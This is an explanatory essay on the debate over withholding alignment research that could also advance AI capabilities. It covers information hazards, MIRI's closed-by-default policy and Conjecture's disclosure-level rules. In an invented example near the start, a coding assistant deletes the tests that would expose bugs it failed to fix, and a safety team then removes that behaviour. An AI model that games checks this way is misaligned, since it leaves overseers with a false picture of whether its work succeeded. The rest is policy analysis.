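# Withholding Alignment Research That Could Also Advance AI Capabilities

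## What is withheld, from whom, and why the question arises

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or to find out whether they do. It includes methods for training models on human judgements of their answers, tests for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. Some of this work also helps developers build more capable systems, which is why some researchers and organisations have kept results private. People have long disagreed about whether they should.

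A system's capabilities are the things it can do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, gives examples of general capabilities: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and making a sequence of decisions in a typical environment. Safety research has a capability side effect when its results also help make AI systems more capable. The guide calls these side effects "capabilities externalities", after the economists' word for effects on people outside a transaction.

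### One result, two uses

A single research result can improve both safety and capabilities. In an invented example, a small safety team builds a tool that traces a language model's mistakes to the parts of the network that caused them. The team uses it on a coding assistant that, when it cannot fix a bug, sometimes deletes the test that would have exposed it. They find the internal signal that precedes the deletions, train the behavior away, and publish a paper on the tool. An engineer at another company rebuilds the tool from the paper and applies it to a model that gets long arithmetic problems wrong. The engineer finds and corrects the step at which the model drops a digit, and the model's score on a mathematics test goes up. The team could hardly have written a version of the paper that was useful only for removing dangerous behavior, because finding out why a model fails takes the same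 skill whatever the failure.

Work meant to improve safety can also improve capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* discusses training on user preferences, which some researchers count as safety work. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them at summarising, answering questions and writing code also makes it better at those tasks. Similarly, a model can become more truthful by being right more often, by being better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or by being more honest about what it holds to be true. Being right more often is a capability, so the paper recommends that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty. It also reports that more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection (flagging inputs unlike their training data), but that some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Researchers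 can therefore avoid some capability gains by choosing what to work on, and the question of secrecy concerns results that would still advance capabilities.

The guide does not treat capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. Someone who withholds a result because it could also advance capabilities therefore has to believe that the extra progress would do more harm than good.

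### Information hazards and the order of technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced terms for this kind of worry in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes any harm to people who rely on an alignment method that does not work.

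Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which information can be risky. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that was already public. When alignment research has capability side effects, the idea hazard is probably the most troublesome, because the readers in question are companies full of skilled engineers who can work out the details themselves.

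The usual argument that faster progress at those companies would do harm is about timing. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people have some influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. On this view, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanotechnology should come before many powers have the means of attack. The working paper *Differential technology development* later restated the idea as a general principle of innovation policy, citing the preferential advancement of low-emission technologies as a precedent.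 In a later version, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues named AI and synthetic biology as fields where this approach may be particularly promising.

Simple arithmetic shows how the principle applies to AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system powerful enough to be catastrophic if it goes wrong is ten years away, and that reliable methods for controlling it are twelve years away. That leaves a dangerous gap of two years. Publishing a result that brings both dates forward by one year does not change the gap. A result that brings the system forward by two years and the control methods by one widens the gap to three years, even though it advances alignment research. A result that brings the control methods forward by three years and the system by one closes the gap. Nobody knows the real figures for any actual paper, and people who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what to publish.

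It is also not settled that AI should come late in the sequence. The same 2002 essay listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help to reduce other risks. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) weighed that benefit against the loss of time to prepare if progress is faster. He expected extra openness to have only a modest influence on speed, and gave more weight to its effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, a leader who needs, for instance, six more months to install and test a control method may have to give up the lead to do so.

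Bostrom clearly favoured openness about safety techniques in particular, provided that sharing them does not "spill over too much" and reveal other things about a project, such as its algorithms. Most of the dispute is about that condition, because a capability side effect is such a spillover and the parties disagree about how much spillover is acceptable.

### Between full publication and full secrecy

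AI researchers have long had strong norms of openness. As evidence, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash against a new journal that put its papers behind a paywall, and conferences that demand code and data. But it also points out that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that papers often lack the detail needed for a straightforward replication.

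*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) sorts the options for releasing research by what is released, when, and to whom. The paper is about faked audio and video, but the same options apply to alignment research, where five matter most.

One option is to delay publication. Authors can set a release date, review the decision every few months, or wait for an event such as another group publishing the same technique. Waiting for such an event suits the worry about side effects rather well, because silence protects much less after rediscovery (others independently finding the withheld result). Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds the condition that authors who delay should announce at once that the material exists and why they are holding it.

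Authors can also publish a finding without the method. For example, they might report that they removed a dangerous behavior from a model without explaining how. This gives weak protection against readers who would use the work to advance capabilities, because they still learn that the result is possible, which may be the most valuable part by Bostrom's account of idea hazards. It also prevents other readers from checking the claim.

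Redaction is more selective, removing only specific information from an otherwise public document. Navaie lists prompts, attack details and a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) as candidates for removal, and asks for a record of the reasons. A related practice is to leave capability ideas out from the start. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a questionnaire with a question about how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The answer is "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't tell from that answer whether the authors cut a passing remark or a major insight.

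The author could also share the result with a trusted group, meaning people or organisations outside the author's own organisation who receive unpublished work on agreed terms. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the research question of whether some results could go only to predetermined recipients who meet standards of information security and ethics.

The strictest choice is not to write the result down. This prevents a document from leaking, but it also prevents colleagues from reading the result and perhaps finding a mistake in it, and the result may be lost when the person who knows it changes jobs.

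Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in finding it. Announcing that a laboratory is withholding an important result may therefore reveal that the result is worth looking for. This complicates proposals like Navaie's, which ask authors to disclose what they hold back.

### Four motives for secrecy

A laboratory may keep a safety result private because publishing it could also advance AI capabilities. Three other reasons often accompany this one, and each is a reason to withhold the result from a different audience.

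The best-known reason for withholding AI research is to prevent misuse, where someone uses the result to do deliberate harm, such as building a weapon or running a fraud. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about malicious applications. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that some researchers supported the decision, while one prominent critic suggested that it was either futile or a media strategy to create hype. Much of the literature on withholding AI research concerns misuse, and its lessons apply only partly to capability side effects. A would-be fraudster may lack technical skill, so withholding ready-to-run software can be a real obstacle. The engineer in the invented example above, however, was skilled and meant no harm. To prevent a capability side effect, a laboratory has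 to keep its result from competent, law-abiding developers, including the best-funded ones in the world.

Protecting trade secrets is an older and more ordinary reason for withholding research. Bostrom defines an intellectual property hazard as the risk that another firm obtains a company's intellectual property and so weakens the company's competitive position. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* judged in 2018 that when AI researchers withheld results, this was usually the reason. A laboratory worried that an alignment result could greatly advance capabilities would also hide it from rival developers, so outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart. One clue is whether the laboratory uses the result in its own models. A company that withholds an insight and then builds it into its next model has protected its lead but still used the insight to advance capabilities.

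A company may also withhold research to avoid embarrassment, which Bostrom also includes in his typology. A study showing that its product deceives users would embarrass it whether or not the study helped anyone build a better model. The company would be withholding such a study from customers, journalists and regulators. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for laboratories that hold back important safety research for commercial reasons such as public relations, marketing or worries about regulation. It argues that incentives for this may exist, but suggests that most safety work that goes unpublished today does so because writing papers takes time and many results are small.

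Withholding research can serve several motives, so a developer can cite a respectable one to hide another. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions partly so that laboratories could not use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Navaie has a similar fear about exceptions for information hazards, and would require anyone who claims one to state who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale. That requirement suits misuse better than side effects, which could come from any competent developer making a better product. Navaie's scheme also uses the same disclosure levels (labels that determine who may see what) for information hazards and commercial confidentiality, so the level alone does not reveal the motive.

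### The positions and what divides them

Four positions have emerged on alignment results with capability side effects:

- **Closed by default.** Results stay internal unless someone decides to release them, a rule that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, adopted in 2018.
- **Shared by degrees.** Each project receives a disclosure level such as secret, private or public, and trusted groups may see some of what the public may not.
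- **Open by default.** Researchers release their results unless someone shows a reason to hold a particular one back.
- **Safety work out, capability work in.** Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, publish much of their safety research and hold back work that advances capabilities, a policy that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has stated openly.

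The disagreement depends first on how long withholding a result would delay others. If three other groups are about to find the same thing, the delay is a few months at most. In the debate over misuse, Whittlestone and Ovadya found that sceptics expected another group to develop and release any sufficiently attractive technology anyway, while others replied that even a short delay could be worthwhile if defenders used the time. It is less clear who would use the time if an alignment result were withheld, since the researchers best placed to do so may be the ones who never saw it.

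People also disagree about the harm withholding does to research. *On closed-door AI safety research* warns that laboratories' safety teams may duplicate each other's work and that of outside researchers, and that rival laboratories may advance capabilities without safety techniques that someone else has already found.

Withholding research also affects whether outsiders can check and trust what they are told. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), an analysis of whether publishing AI research helps or hinders misuse, notes that openness lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold those laboratories to account. Bostrom gives a reason why this may matter more for safety than for other research. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether their system is capable but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily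 deceive themselves about its safety, and outside critics are one of the few correctives.

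## Keeping research closed by default: the case made by MIRI

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of nondisclosure by default for most of its research. It would usually release a result only when it expected a specific benefit to safety, which meant giving up most of the outside criticism that publication brings. Nate Soares, then its executive director, gave the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post that several of the staff helped to write. Soares (2018) wanted to explain his own view of the decision, and did not claim that every rational person in his position would do the same.

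Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop publishing all its findings. It quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step was useful, if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences.

### Becoming less confused

Soares calls MIRI's kind of research "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example is infinity. A ten-year-old who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. Soares, though a lesser mathematician, avoided this confusion at twenty because Georg Cantor and others had since worked out coherent concepts that anyone could learn.

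MIRI thought the study of AI was still at a confused stage. Engineers can build capable systems without knowing exactly what it means for a system to aim at something, just as evolution produced humans without any model of the process. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet humans invented birth control. Soares feared that developers who train a powerful system toward one goal might likewise get one that pursues another. He did not think anyone could yet state this problem precisely.

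Logical induction, one of MIRI's earlier results, is an example of successful deconfusion. It is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It had no practical use in 2018, but Soares valued it because nobody could have written down such a theory a few years earlier.

The programme that MIRI began in 2017 was more ambitious. Modern AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time in whichever direction reduces its errors. MIRI wanted a different foundation that people could understand from the start and that would apply as broadly as gradient descent, though it need not be as fast or as easy to use. Worrying about capability side effects seems reasonable here, because capability researchers might well want a second general method of this sort, even if the first version ran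 slowly.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two pieces of mathematics to show how differently a successful theory of alignment might turn out.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, and the small errors can add up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic keeps track of these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a quantity is known only to lie between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root is given as between 1.974 and 2.025. To multiply two intervals, the program multiplies each end of one by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. This takes more work than a single multiplication, so people use the method to be sure that the error is no larger than they assumed, not for speed.

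Discovering interval arithmetic would not risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Soares thought that if MIRI's insights turned out to be like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

Probability theory is the other case. It cannot by itself tell whether a picture shows a cat, and an engineer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. For instance, engineers commonly train a classifier by adjusting it to give the correct label a higher probability. The seventeenth-century mathematicians who worked out the odds in dice games could not have foreseen this. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, it was much less clear that publishing them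 would do good.

MIRI could not tell in advance which sort of result it would find, so Soares concluded that it should be cautious about releasing results and delay publication, possibly for a very long time. The argument works because a laboratory that withholds a result can still publish it later, but it cannot undo publication. Uncertainty alone would not favour delay, since publishing late also has drawbacks.

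Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insight has an 80% chance of being like interval arithmetic, in which case publishing it now does 10 units of good and publishing it in five years does 7. There is a 20% chance that it is like probability theory, in which case publishing it does 50 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. If the laboratory instead waits five years, finds out which kind of insight it has, and publishes only if it is harmless, the expected value is 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. If the other figures stay the same, waiting is better whenever the possible harm exceeds 12 units.

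This assumes that the laboratory will know more after five years. If a small group working alone learns nothing about where its idea leads, it will face the same gamble later with less to gain. Soares's own example is discouraging, because about three centuries passed between the early work on dice and the first learning machines. The calculation also assumes that nobody else publishes the idea in the meantime. Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the more likely rediscovery became and the less time others would have to build on the result.

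He also thought the case for secrecy was weaker if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was close. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was about to produce AGI, a new theory would have little time to influence capability research and would be valuable mostly for direct use on deep learning systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

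MIRI's leaders have since come to expect AGI sooner. By this reasoning, an abstract theory found today needs less protection than one from 2018, because its side effects might take decades to appear. This does not apply to interpretability and other research on current models, where side effects might appear within months. MIRI's argument fits slow, theoretical work best, and much alignment research is no longer like that.

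### Thinking without an audience

MIRI also intended the policy to speed up its own research. Its researchers knew that an idea about alignment might lead to a capability advance five or ten years later. Many of them, including Soares, reported flinching from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to think through. Soares suspected that the ideas they avoided might include most of those they were looking for.

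MIRI had held retreats where everyone knew nothing would leave the room, except perhaps after a long and irritating process. Participants said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there. Nondisclosure by default extends this arrangement to ordinary work. Researchers can share an idea with colleagues at once and consider whether it is safe to release only when someone wants to publish it. This would help even if most fears about releasing ideas turned out to be silly.

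The evidence for this gain is thin. MIRI gave no figures, and the participants were reporting on their own state of mind. Retreats also differ from ordinary weeks in other ways. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) noted that small research retreats often produce unusually productive conversations, and attributed much of the retreats' energy to their novelty and fixed length, neither of which requires secrecy.

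Explaining unfinished work to outsiders also takes time that researchers could spend on the work itself. Soares compared MIRI's early results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who explored electromagnetism largely by intuition and filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and most scientists could happily wait for those. Soares expected MIRI's understanding to condense in a similar way, and saw little point in trying to convey it to others before then. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work. He added that researchers concentrate better when they do not have to think about how their ideas will look to others, and that many start-up founders had found the same when working in secret.

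The Faraday example can also support keeping research open by default. Maxwell, who was forty years younger than Faraday and did not work for him, could improve on Faraday's work because he could read it.

Lack of time is a good reason not to spend months polishing a paper, but a weaker reason to keep rough notes private. Saying that outsiders would get little from the results is also somewhat inconsistent with fearing what capability researchers would do with them. Soares could answer that the results were useless in 2018 and might become dangerous by 2028, but alignment researchers elsewhere would have had the same ten years to find a use for them.

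### The price, and who would pay it

Soares said he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. With less of its work public, MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and try them out on joint projects, and donors would find it harder to judge whether it deserved funding. MIRI would also get less feedback from visitors and scholars elsewhere, and would do less to speed up their research. Secrecy would also create administrative work and social strain.

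MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruits, partly through workshops for computer scientists. Soares was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere, though he called the damage to collaboration with them a real drawback. He expected MIRI to suffer most of the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years before. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, and MIRI had decided that it was better suited to research than to outreach. Soares predicted that, on balance, the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly.

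*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) brought the post to LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Several of the comments there were about people outside MIRI. Donald Hobson pointed out that many of the people who would make the important breakthroughs were probably not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would be reading its existing work to learn the subject and test their ability. Hobson suggested putting material online once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe, and thought dedicated readers would make do with rough scraps. TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims and effects, expected duplicating MIRI's existing insights to be frustrating, but understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

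Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building the field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about its own research progress. That is probably the fairest short judgement of it. But if the aim is for somebody to solve the alignment problem in time, other researchers' progress matters too, and the policy is justified only if MIRI gains more from privacy than everyone else loses.

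In the discussion that Bensinger started, John Maxwell described a practice at NASA in which three teams independently write the same software and the system follows the majority when the versions disagree. The idea is that different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Maxwell saw this as an argument for having several independent AI safety teams. Secrecy would help keep such teams independent, but they would eventually have to compare their answers.

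The policy also had supporters. David Manheim recognised the problem of researchers censoring their own thoughts from his knowledge of biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain dangers in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that being unable to discuss some of what they think about is a real drawback for researchers. In biosecurity, though, the worry is misuse rather than advancing capabilities as a side effect.

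### The programme fails

In 2018, nobody working on MIRI's new research expected it to end soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's December 2020 strategy update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. They felt it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling back the research and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old lines of research, and others moved on to new experiments.

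This is the sort of data that Clark had hoped for, but it is hard to interpret. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. He did not mention secrecy, but it could have contributed, since an outside expert who had seen the theory in 2018 might have found a flaw and saved MIRI two years. It is just as possible that the problem was too hard for anyone and that the project would have failed just as quickly in public. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because they have not seen the theory or the code.

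Two of the problems that Soares predicted did not cripple MIRI. According to MIRI, it received $4.38 million in 2020 from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* records that MIRI's team was at its largest that year, and that it then ran no public fundraiser until late 2025. Donors kept funding research that most people could not see. Easy funding has a drawback here, because having to persuade sceptical donors is one of the usual ways that a struggling project is noticed.

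MIRI never closed all its research. In 2020, for example, it published Cartesian frames, a way of modelling an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. But it kept most of its other research private by default, and it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

### A closed project seen from inside

A later project gives a closer view of how secrecy worked in practice. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) covers the year from September 2022, when Kwa was on a small MIRI team that Soares mentored part-time. The team hoped to gain fundamental insights into how an idealised goal-directed mind would think, but Kwa was disappointed with what it produced.

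Soares kept most of his detailed technical ideas from the team because they were close to capability insights. The team needed his approval to pass on the ideas he did share. According to Kwa, the fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI.

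But the project's purpose was to absorb that way of thinking, so the team could hardly say which ideas were its own. Before sharing anything, its members would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas each insight had come from, and this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later wrote that he had perhaps not made it clear to the rest of the team that the agreement left such decisions to the judgement of another member, Vivek Hebbar. Either way, MIRI had adopted its policy partly to free researchers from this kind of hesitation, yet the team faced it whenever someone wanted outside advice.

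Kwa came to think that the team had been too cautious. When the team talked to a researcher outside the project, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. This is better evidence that secrecy harms research than the failure of the 2017 programme, because it shows how the harm happened: secrecy delayed useful criticism. But it is one person's account of one project, and Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's research methods and the difficulty of communicating with Soares. The dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues therefore presents secrecy as one problem among several.

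Kwa suggested that a team could instead work in public until it begins to get impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. That might have brought the criticism in time. But it would not satisfy anyone who takes the example of probability theory seriously, because the dangerous insight in that case looks unimpressive for a very long time.

Some people want closed research but do not think MIRI made good use of it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* argues that a central organisation could reconcile secrecy with the exchange of ideas if the best researchers all joined it and shared their work freely with each other but not with outsiders, and criticises MIRI for falling short of this. Kwa's experience suggests why it may be difficult. People who believe an idea is dangerous in the wrong hands are likely to be careful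 with it among colleagues too, especially new ones.

### After the turn to policy

In 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It now campaigns for an international agreement to halt the race to build AI that is smarter than humans. The 2018 policy of keeping research closed by default was based partly on the belief that MIRI should leave outreach to others. MIRI no longer holds that belief, though it did not present the change in priorities as a judgement on secrecy.

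MIRI does not appear to have released the closed research or withdrawn the policy, although its leaders have written extensively about their general views. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one commenter objected that MIRI had withheld most of its work, which seemed a poor way to raise money from the public. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the commenter wrote, MIRI could at least say how many hours had gone into them and whether they were still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years ago for fear of speeding progress toward superintelligence, but that it had a different reason for not publishing a complete list of its outputs and spending. It wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee accepted that donors who wanted a specific product should give MIRI less.

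The employee, speaking personally, also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". Those dates do not quite match the programme that began in 2017, and an outsider cannot tell whether the two were the same.

If the closed research came to nothing, there is less reason to keep it secret, which is why Kwa was less worried about discussing the later project. An account of the failed theory could spare other researchers the same attempt, and might show which of Soares's three explanations was right. MIRI may still think parts of the research are risky to publish, since Soares and others had some hope for the underlying theory even in 2020. Or perhaps nobody wants to spend months writing up something that did not work.

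## Sharing by degrees: disclosure levels, access lists and trusted groups

There are many possible audiences between a single organisation, which is where MIRI kept its results by default, and the general public. Some alignment researchers therefore think the useful question is whom to share a result with. A finding that would help a frontier developer train models faster might be safe with five colleagues, or with a second alignment group whose members have promised to keep it private. These people could supply some of the criticism that closed research lacks. But somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and what they may do with what they learn, and the members have to keep their word.

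Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is probably the most detailed public set of such rules. Conjecture, a for-profit alignment start-up in London, was studying large language models and expected that its staff would come across ways to make them more capable. It published the policy so that others could hold the company to it and organisations with similar rules could talk to each other more freely.

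### Three levels and a coordinator

The policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and Conjecture explicitly left out information that would merely embarrass it. The policy's examples of hazards include code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture is using, or is interested in, a published technique, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

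Conjecture gives each project one of three disclosure levels. Only people named in an access document may know about a secret project, and the document also lists any details they have agreed to share more widely. A private project is open to whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and another alignment organisation. Anyone may know about a public project. Conjecture preferred to label whole projects because single ideas are hard to keep track of, and accepted that this would make some harmless material secret.

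An "appointed infohazard coordinator" has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture gave this role to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order. The rules for setting and changing a level are stricter in one direction than in the other:

| Change | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Starting a project as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator must justify a refusal |
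| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private to public | Every project member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public or private to secret | The person proposing it convinces the coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

One worried employee can therefore start a secret project, but an employee who wants to publish it cannot do so alone. This guards against the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most optimistic member of a group to act on everyone's behalf.

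Under Conjecture's policy, staff sign nondisclosure agreements, and anyone who leaks on purpose, including a senior leader, loses their job immediately. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional and must be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, the next person in line judges the case. Conjecture promises to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people will report them quickly. It cannot dismiss someone at a partner organisation, so it relies on the damage a leak would do to that person's reputation in a small field.

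### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture justified restricting access with a short calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. Sharing a secret with only five people who are each 95% reliable raises the chance of keeping it from 21% to 77%.

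Multiplying the chances is correct only if each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, which is unlikely in a small company. Colleagues have the same training and go through the same stressful periods, and when one starts talking at a party, others may join in. If people tend to keep or break secrets together, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than Conjecture's figures. If either all 30 keep quiet or all 30 talk, it equals the chance that any one person keeps the secret, which is 99%, 95% or 90%. The average number of leakers stays the same (1.5 people at 95%), so leaks are less frequent but involve more people.

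One person's leak can also make others less likely to leak, for instance if a dismissal frightens them into silence. If each person is 99% reliable, this hardly matters, because the chance of no leak would be 70% even if no two people ever both leaked. So Conjecture's warning is sound for a staff of fairly unreliable people who act independently, but weaker for a close-knit team.

Conjecture gave no period for its percentages, although it noted that secrets are harder to keep for longer. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping quiet for one year, and the years are independent too, there is a 22% chance that all 30 people keep the secret for five years. The calculation also treats every leak alike, so telling a spouse who works in a hospital counts the same as telling an engineer at a frontier developer. Telling the spouse would probably do less harm, unless the spouse passed it on.

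### One result, from discovery to release

An invented example shows how the rules work together. A researcher at a company with Conjecture's policy is studying how a small language model stores facts, as part of a public interpretability project. She notices that some layers stop changing early in training, and that freezing them at that point cuts training time by a third. She tells the project leader in person instead of posting a graph of the result in the team's chat channel.

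The leader and the coordinator set up a separate secret project. They go through what the information covers, where it already exists, who knows it and who should. The access document starts with four names, including a colleague who saw the graph over lunch. The notes go into a folder that only these four people can open. They agree that they may tell others at the company only that the project is about training.

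A month later the researcher wants help from an engineer who can run larger tests. She asks the leader, who informs the other two. One objects because the engineer shares a flat with someone from a frontier developer. The coordinator hears the objection and lets the engineer in anyway. At a conference, the researcher meets a stranger with a very similar idea. She is allowed to find out how far the stranger has got, but not to exchange details, even if they are unlikely to meet again.

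The larger tests show that the time saving disappears in big models. But the frozen layers turn out to be useful for finding things a model has learned that don't appear in its answers. All five people on the list agree to make the project private and to include an alignment group elsewhere. The researcher checks whether anyone in that group already knows about the project, explains the restrictions to her contact there, and tells her own colleagues that she has done so. The contact finds a mistake in one experiment. After the researcher corrects it, the five agree to publish, as do most of the outside advisers. (Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, for this role.) The paper appears perhaps eight months after the graph.

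If the engineer had refused, the result would have stayed secret. One early reader of the policy noticed that each person who joins a secret project gains a veto over disclosing it. This makes disclosure harder as more people join, when it should become easier, because a result that 20 people know is already less secret.

### Objections to the policy

Another reader expected approvals to be slow, because a project would need consent from a coordinator who is not on the team and is often busy. The team may then put off talking to people who could help, and learn months later how much time it has lost. The reader thought coordinators should be required to answer very quickly. Conjecture considered some delay desirable, because it stops people from sharing on impulse.

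Conjecture's critics objected in 2023 that the policy gave the chief executive, Leahy, too much power. He could see everything, while other employees might not know that a project existed, which would make it hard for them to judge the company's strategy or even tell whether its work was adding to the danger. The outside advisers do little to solve this, because Conjecture planned to consult them on publishing a project, and perhaps on suspected leaks by its leaders, but not on strategy. A second coordinator from outside the management might have helped.

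Conjecture discussed the strain of secrecy on staff. Many of its employees were young immigrants who socialized mostly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. Someone who feels isolated is also more likely to let a secret slip. Conjecture considered giving people a mixture of secret and open projects, or letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project, but promised neither. It also wrote that it should generally avoid hiring people who struggle to keep secrets.

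The most serious gap is that the policy specifies who decides but gives little guidance on how. It has a list of presumed hazards and a few example situations. In one, an employee thinks some experiments have a very small chance of advancing capabilities. Conjecture suggests that the employee may discuss the idea if it also helps alignment, but does not say what counts as small. It intended to write better guidelines after a few months' trial. The policy's advice on honesty is also hard to follow, because employees should be open about the policy when asked directly but should usually avoid implying that they know anything hazardous.

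Conjecture knew that secrecy had a drawback. "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food," it wrote, meaning that they are valuable only when shared.

### After Conjecture changed direction

In November 2022, four months after publishing the policy, Conjecture moved from its first research programme, much of which was interpretability, to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in human-like ways. Many of its interpretability researchers later left. The company withheld details of the new plan, saying they were hazardous, and in the following months it did not answer readers who asked for a concrete research path. Critics suggested showing the details to a small number of trusted researchers. The policy already allowed this, since the list of people who know a secret can include outsiders.

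Conjecture reported that many people had expressed support for the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. The policy therefore helped collaboration much less than hoped, because that benefit depended on both sides having such rules. One reader had asked for a report after six months, but noted that Conjecture might not be able to write one without leaking something. No such report seems to have appeared, so outsiders do not know whether the policy prevented any leaks or how much research it delayed.

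### A network across organisations

MIRI's Nate Soares wanted a trusted group much larger than one company. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share their insights freely with each other and commit not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought interpretability was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that making the research private too early would stunt a field that needed to grow. But he expected that, if the field succeeded, it would reach such insights before it made AI safe, and would then have to work in private.

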